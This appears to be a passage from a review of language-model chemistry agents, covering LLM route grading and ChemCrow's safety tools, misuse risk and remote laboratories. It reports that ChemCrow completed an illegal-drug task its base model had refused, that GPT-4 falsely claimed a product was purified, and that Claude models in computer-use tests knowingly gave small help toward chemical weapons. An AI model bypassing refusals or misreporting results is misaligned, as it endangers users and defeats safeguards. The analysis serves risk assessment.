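Andres Bran and Philippe Schwaller, who co-wrote the ChemCrow paper, later built a system that relies on a language model to judge chemistry. In *Chemical reasoning in LLMs unlocks steerable synthesis planning and reaction mechanism elucidation*, Bran, Neukomm and colleagues (2025) observe that language models analyse molecules and routes well but struggle to write valid structures, so they use conventional software to propose the chemistry and the model to judge it. This is nearly the reverse of the 2024 argument that a model that could not produce the answer could not assess it either.

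In the system, later named Synthegy, a chemist names a target and describes the kind of route they want, such as one that forms a certain ring early. A planning program generates many candidate routes. The language model goes through the reactions in each route, written as text with the SMILES of every intermediate, and scores how well the route fits the request. To test the scores, the researchers wrote a script for each request that finds the relevant reaction and calculates a score from its position in the route. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave scores that tracked the scripts'. GPT-4o mini did no better than chance, even on short routes. All the models had trouble with the longest routes, of up to 50 reactions, partly because they lumped reactions together instead of examining them one by one.

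A second experiment tested knowledge of reaction mechanisms, the small movements of electrons by which a reaction proceeds. For each step of 12 known mechanisms, a model scored the correct next move and five legal alternatives. Random scoring would put the correct move first about 17% of the time. Averaged over the 12 reactions, the results were:

| Model | Correct move ranked first | Range across reactions |
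|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 5–70% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 18–70% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50% | 18–80% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67% | 18–95% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79% | 42–100% |

Every model did the same task, so the differences come mostly from the models themselves. Models that know less chemistry grade it worse, which supports half of the argument from missing knowledge. The differences also show how quickly the 2024 verdict, which was qualified with "for now", began to go out of date. OpenAI released GPT-4o in the month the ChemCrow article appeared, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out less than a year later.

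The synthesis test is narrower than the job EvaluatorGPT had, though. A script can check that a ring forms early, but a route that satisfies the request can still fail in the lab. The planning software also works backwards from the target, so every route the model was given was at least meant to end at the right molecule. A model could do well on this test without being able to catch the error in GPT-4's Takemoto route.

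Comparison with chemists came later. The journal *Matter* published the work in April 2026, and EPFL's *AI helps chemists design molecules step by step* reports a double-blind study in which 36 chemists made 368 valid evaluations and agreed with the system 71.2% of the time on average. If each evaluation was a choice between two routes, guessing would give 50%, so the model's judgments clearly reflected something that chemists care about. Whether 71.2% is good depends on how often two chemists agree with each other, which EPFL's account doesn't give. The model is nearly as good as a colleague if that figure is about 75%, but much worse if it is 95%.

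The 2025 work therefore substantially revises the 2024 verdict for one job, sorting many plausible routes by how well they match a chemist's wishes. A grader that is often right is valuable there because it saves the chemist from reading hundreds of routes, and a person still looks at the best few. There is much less evidence that a language model can judge whether one system's chemistry is more correct than another's, which is what EvaluatorGPT had to do.

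The division between proposing and judging has also become less clear. By December 2025, *Synthelite* (Nguyen, Armstrong et al., 2025), again with Bran and Schwaller among its authors, was using language models to propose synthesis steps directly.

Researchers in 2026 use both language models and expert chemists as graders. *Rachel* (2026), which describes a system for planning syntheses with a language model, had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 grade four routes to each of 58 molecules on four separate qualities. The graders, which came from different companies, saw the routes in random order and without the names of the methods. They saw only SMILES, so fluent prose could not raise a route's score. Both gave Rachel slightly lower marks than a plain language model on one of the four qualities, selectivity and manageability. This design deals with most of the faults in EvaluatorGPT's set-up,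 but two models can still share a mistaken belief about chemistry. *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (2026) used expert chemists as graders. Claude Opus 4.8 found the decisive step in each published synthesis, and the chemists then scored those steps and the planner's own, one at a time, in a blind test.

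## Misuse, accidents and the safety checks

Someone could deliberately use ChemCrow to make something dangerous, a problem researchers call dual use, or someone with a harmless aim could follow a wrong or incomplete answer and have an accident. Refusing a request can prevent misuse, but a person who wants to make an ordinary compound safely needs correct instructions and good warnings. The April 2023 preprint discusses both problems, while the journal article mainly discusses accidents.

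### The three safety tools

Whenever a user asks for a synthesis, ChemCrow automatically runs ControlledChemicalCheck, which looks for chemical weapons and their precursors (the chemicals used to make them). The tool compares the requested molecule with lists from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the international treaty against such weapons, and the Australia Group, a set of governments that coordinate their export controls. If the molecule is on a list, ChemCrow stops. Otherwise, the tool finds the listed molecule with the highest Tanimoto similarity to it, a score for shared structural features, and gives a warning if the score exceeds 0.35.

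A similarity threshold of 0.35 is fairly cautious. The three training molecules most similar to ChemCrow's new chromophore scored only slightly higher, and one of them absorbed light at a clearly different wavelength from the other two. If those scores came from the same method, molecules just above the threshold can behave quite differently. Stopping at every such score would block a lot of ordinary chemistry, so it makes sense that the tool only warns. A warning helps honest users but does little to restrain someone who intends harm. The score also measures structure rather than toxicity, so a low score doesn't show that a molecule is safe.

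ExplosiveCheck looks up a molecule in PubChem and reads its rating under the Globally Harmonized System, an international scheme of hazard classes and labels. ChemCrow also runs this check automatically when a user asks for a synthesis, and gives a warning or an error if the rating is "Explosive". In the DEET run, the tool reported that the molecules were not known to be explosive. This result doesn't rule out that they are explosive, because a compound may have no rating. This limitation matters most for new molecules, which ChemCrow can also propose.

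SafetySummary collects PubChem's data on a molecule and has a language model summarise it under four headings: dangers to the person handling the molecule, official hazard ratings, environmental risks, and whether it is a controlled chemical. Where PubChem has no data, GPT-4 is allowed to fill the gap from its training, but the summary must state this. This makes the summary more complete, but GPT-4's additions can't be checked against PubChem.

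Bran and colleagues use paracetamol to show how ChemCrow handles a permitted request. The user asked for a synthesis and safety information. The molecule was not on the control lists, so ChemCrow continued and added general laboratory precautions to the procedure.

Some of the rules are in ChemCrow's program code, which runs the same way every time. Others are instructions in GPT-4's prompt, which GPT-4 can skip or misapply. The journal article illustrates the checks with the paracetamol request and one that ChemCrow stopped. These two examples show that the checks can work, but not how often the checks miss a harmful request or stop a harmless one.

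### Accidents

Laboratories normally admit only people with training, but a program can give a procedure to anyone. Bran and colleagues recognise that somebody could get hurt trying ChemCrow's recommendations, and they offer the safety tools as a partial safeguard.

All three tools look up single molecules, but many laboratory accidents happen when chemicals are combined. In *Risks of AI scientists*, a perspective article in *Nature Communications*, Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent can follow every step correctly and still produce a toxic gas or a dangerous by-product. An experienced chemist would often anticipate this. ChemCrow's reaction predictor missed a by-product in the boiling-point task. That by-product was a common solvent, but missing a toxic one would be much more serious.

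Wrong answers can also mislead a user about what is in the flask. GPT-4, for example, falsely reported that the DEET had been purified. Someone who relied on that report and used the product would be exposed to whatever else was in the mixture. None of the three safety tools would catch this error, because DEET is legal and doesn't explode.

Bran and colleagues argue that tools reduce such accidents by replacing GPT-4's guesses with reliable facts, and the expert panel's grades for correctness support this claim. They also suggest better training data, built-in validation or peer review, and encouraging users to check answers against the literature and with experts. The last suggestion is sensible for a chemist but less useful for a beginner, who may not know which parts of an answer to doubt. A review system would need a better reviewer than the GPT-4 of 2023, which praised a route that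 led to the wrong molecule when it was used as EvaluatorGPT.

### How the paper's account of misuse changed

Bran and colleagues warned of a "significant risk of misuse" in the April 2023 abstract and included a section on dual use in the paper. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but the team wrote that "these safeguards become fragile when applied to systems like ChemCrow". They described a scenario in which a malicious user had ChemCrow help develop a new toxic substance, and wrote that further measures against such threats were essential.

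One of the preprint's 12 tasks, which concerned an illegal drug, also provided some evidence for the claim about safeguards. Plain GPT-4 declined on legal grounds and gave general safety advice, while ChemCrow, which runs on the same model, carried out the task. The authors redacted the synthesis and presented the case as an example of how tools can enable unintended use. The case shows that a model's refusal on its own doesn't guarantee that an agent built on it will also refuse. It doesn't show why the results differed, because each system answered only once and the two had different instructions as well as different tools.

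The misuse scenario was still in the preprint on 16 June 2023 but had been removed by 21 June. By October, the section on dual use and the warning in the abstract had also been removed. The risk section of the 18-tool preprint starts with "unintended risks", and neither that version nor the journal article explains the change.

The safety measures changed over the same period. The April preprint listed safety checks and expert review as measures that "could be considered for integration". The later versions describe checks that stop ChemCrow when it meets a controlled chemical. The journal article has a stronger defence against misuse than the first preprint, but it discusses misuse much less. It describes ControlledChemicalCheck as a tool to reduce "unintended risks", although the tool's list of chemical weapons is at least as relevant to deliberate misuse.

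In the journal article, Bran and colleagues also added the argument that ChemCrow presents risks similar to those of using its open-source tools individually, so extensive mitigation strategies are "not currently essential". They wrote that developers should consider such strategies if new tools bring notable new risks.

### Is ChemCrow no riskier than its parts?

The best support for this argument is that most of the tools were already public. Anyone could download the name converter OPSIN, search PubChem or register for free access to IBM's reaction models, and keeping ChemCrow private would not have changed that.

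"Open-source" is too broad a description, though, because the article itself describes the robot platform and the software behind a tool that names reactions as proprietary. This helps the article's case on safety, since the owner of a service can check who is using it and refuse access, which nobody can do once a program is on a user's own computer. But part of the safety then depends on the owners' controls, and it would be lost if someone replaced those services with unrestricted ones.

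Another point in ChemCrow's favour is that, according to Bran and colleagues, human operators and expert chemists heavily review and control the work on any automated chemical platform. ChemCrow also asks for permission before it launches a synthesis. This gives the user a chance to catch a mistake that could cause an accident, but it does little against misuse because the same person makes the request and approves it. Protection against misuse has to come from the platform's operator, and the article gives no details of how that review works.

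The argument is weakest on the effect of combining the tools. As the authors acknowledge, an expert could probably get the same results from the separate tools. But they also write in the abstract that ChemCrow "lowers barriers for non-experts", and in the section on risk that it empowers non-experts by combining the tools' outputs. If this lets beginners do things that were previously too hard for them, it helps those with bad purposes as well as those with good ones. ChemCrow may therefore increase the number of people who can get an expert's results, even if it doesn't change what an expert can do.

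Bran and colleagues could reply that planning is only one of several barriers to making a weapon. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, partly supports this. Making highly toxic chemicals illicitly has historically required ingredients, specialised equipment, supply chains and a lot of tacit knowledge, the skill people gain from troubleshooting and scaling up reactions themselves. ChemCrow doesn't provide most of these to someone working outside a robotic laboratory. But the working group also concludes that AI planning tools can lower the technical barriers to finding a route and shorten the search. This adds some risk, even if the other barriers remain.

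How much ChemCrow lowers the barrier is unknown, because the study did not compare beginners who had ChemCrow with beginners who had only the separate tools. Such a comparison, on harmless tasks, would have directly tested the claim about non-experts. Judging from the public logs, the effect may have been modest in 2023, since ChemCrow's steps were simple and it sometimes needed help from a person who knew the robot. But someone who has never seen a SMILES string may be unable to do a step that a chemist finds simple.

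The conclusion also depends on the separate tools being safe enough. If they are risky, a combination of them could need strong precautions even if it is no riskier than the tools themselves. The April preprint cited earlier work on the dual use of chemical software. In the best-known case, summarised by OPCW, Fabio Urbina and colleagues changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model in 2022 and had it generate tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be very toxic. Some were related to known weapons. These were only computer predictions, and producing an actual substance would take much more. Still, the case shows that a single tool can raise concern without being connected to a language model.

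In 2023, Quintina Campbell, Jonathan Herington and ChemCrow's co-author Andrew White responded to the same concern by proposing to add noise to the sensitive parts of chemical datasets, so that models trained on the data would predict poorly in those areas. Their method targets individual tools, which suggests that the public availability of such tools does not resolve the concern.

The argument is therefore more convincing about responsibility than about risk. Developers can reasonably concentrate on the danger their own system adds, but that doesn't mean the total danger is small, or that the added danger is negligible when the system is designed to make the tools easier to use.

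### Remote laboratories

The OPCW concludes that connecting planning software to a robot could, in principle, let a user design and make complex molecules without handling the ingredients or operating any equipment. Authorities often look for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment, but those purchases would reveal only part of the activity in such an arrangement. Neither planning software nor a remote laboratory has quite this effect alone. ChemCrow's DEET run was a small, harmless example in which the synthesis took place far from the user.

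The working group based its conclusions on published research and 26 presentations, and did not test whether a malicious user could succeed. It also explains why remote laboratories could be easier to supervise than ordinary ones. Their digital systems can record what users request, and an operator can require users to identify themselves before submitting a job, while a private laboratory may do neither. Whether the connection increases the overall risk therefore depends heavily on the operator. The heavy human review that Bran and colleagues described may have been in place at IBM, but the technology doesn't require it. The OPCW group notes that remote laboratories already run procedures with minimal human intervention.

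Its proposed precautions apply mainly to the companies that supply the services. They could verify users' identities and, where appropriate, their stated purposes. They could also screen requests for prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals and test models for dangerous abilities before release. The group also wants the OPCW to keep an up-to-date list of suppliers and to identify signs of misuse that national authorities could recognise, such as unusual patterns of requests. ChemCrow's check against the control lists is an early version of the screening, but it doesn't establish who the user is or why they are asking. A supplier could find out at least some of this.

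Tang and colleagues describe ChemCrow's safety tool as one that reviews requests. They similarly argue that safety work must also cover what an agent does afterwards, because actions that are harmless individually can be harmful in a particular context. They recommend limiting the actions available to an agent, requiring users to have training and a licence, and having human experts approve the use of critical tools. Under the last recommendation, someone other than the user would approve some ChemCrow launches.

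Tang and colleagues acknowledge that more thorough checks make an agent slower. Requiring a committee to review even routine requests, such as one for paracetamol, would also remove most of the convenience that ChemCrow offers. Their proposal to start with well-understood, low-risk tasks and expand as an agent proves safe is more practical, though someone still has to decide which tasks are low-risk. They did not develop or test attacks on existing systems, so their article argues for these controls but doesn't measure how well they work.

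They also criticise how researchers test scientific agents. The benchmark SciMT-Safety, for instance, measures harmlessness by whether a system rejects malicious requests, so an agent could get a perfect score and still cause an accident during a legitimate task. The same objection applies to ChemCrow's weapons check.

### Newer models

Bran and colleagues made their judgement conditional on the tools, saying that new ones might require stronger precautions. A new language model could require them too, because replacing GPT-4 with a model that knows more chemistry would change the risk even if ChemCrow's 18 tools stayed the same.

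By 2026, at least one developer considered its models a concern even without ChemCrow's tools. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats several of them as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create, obtain and use known chemical or biological weapons. These are much the same people as the non-experts in ChemCrow's abstract. An agent built on such a model could be dangerous even if it is no riskier than its parts, because the model is one of those parts.

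Not every new model falls into this group. Anthropic thinks, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons. The category for the stronger models is a decision about how to treat them, and doesn't show how many beginners would succeed with their help. It also doesn't separate chemistry from biology. According to the review, Anthropic's next level of risk concerns whether models can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers, and the newest automated test for it is a task in designing RNA sequences. That is a biological task, so it reveals little about whether a model could do an expert chemist's work. The review calls for new tests, more trials with human participants and independent assessments.

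Newer evidence also bears on the April 2023 claim that safeguards weaken when a model can act. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to harmful misuse in some tests where they operated a computer. In some instances they knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapon development. Anthropic called the risk low but not negligible. The finding fits what Bran and colleagues wrote in their first preprint and later removed, but it doesn't prove that access to a computer caused the behaviour. Testing that would require giving the same model the same requests with and without the ability to act, and comparing how often it refuses.
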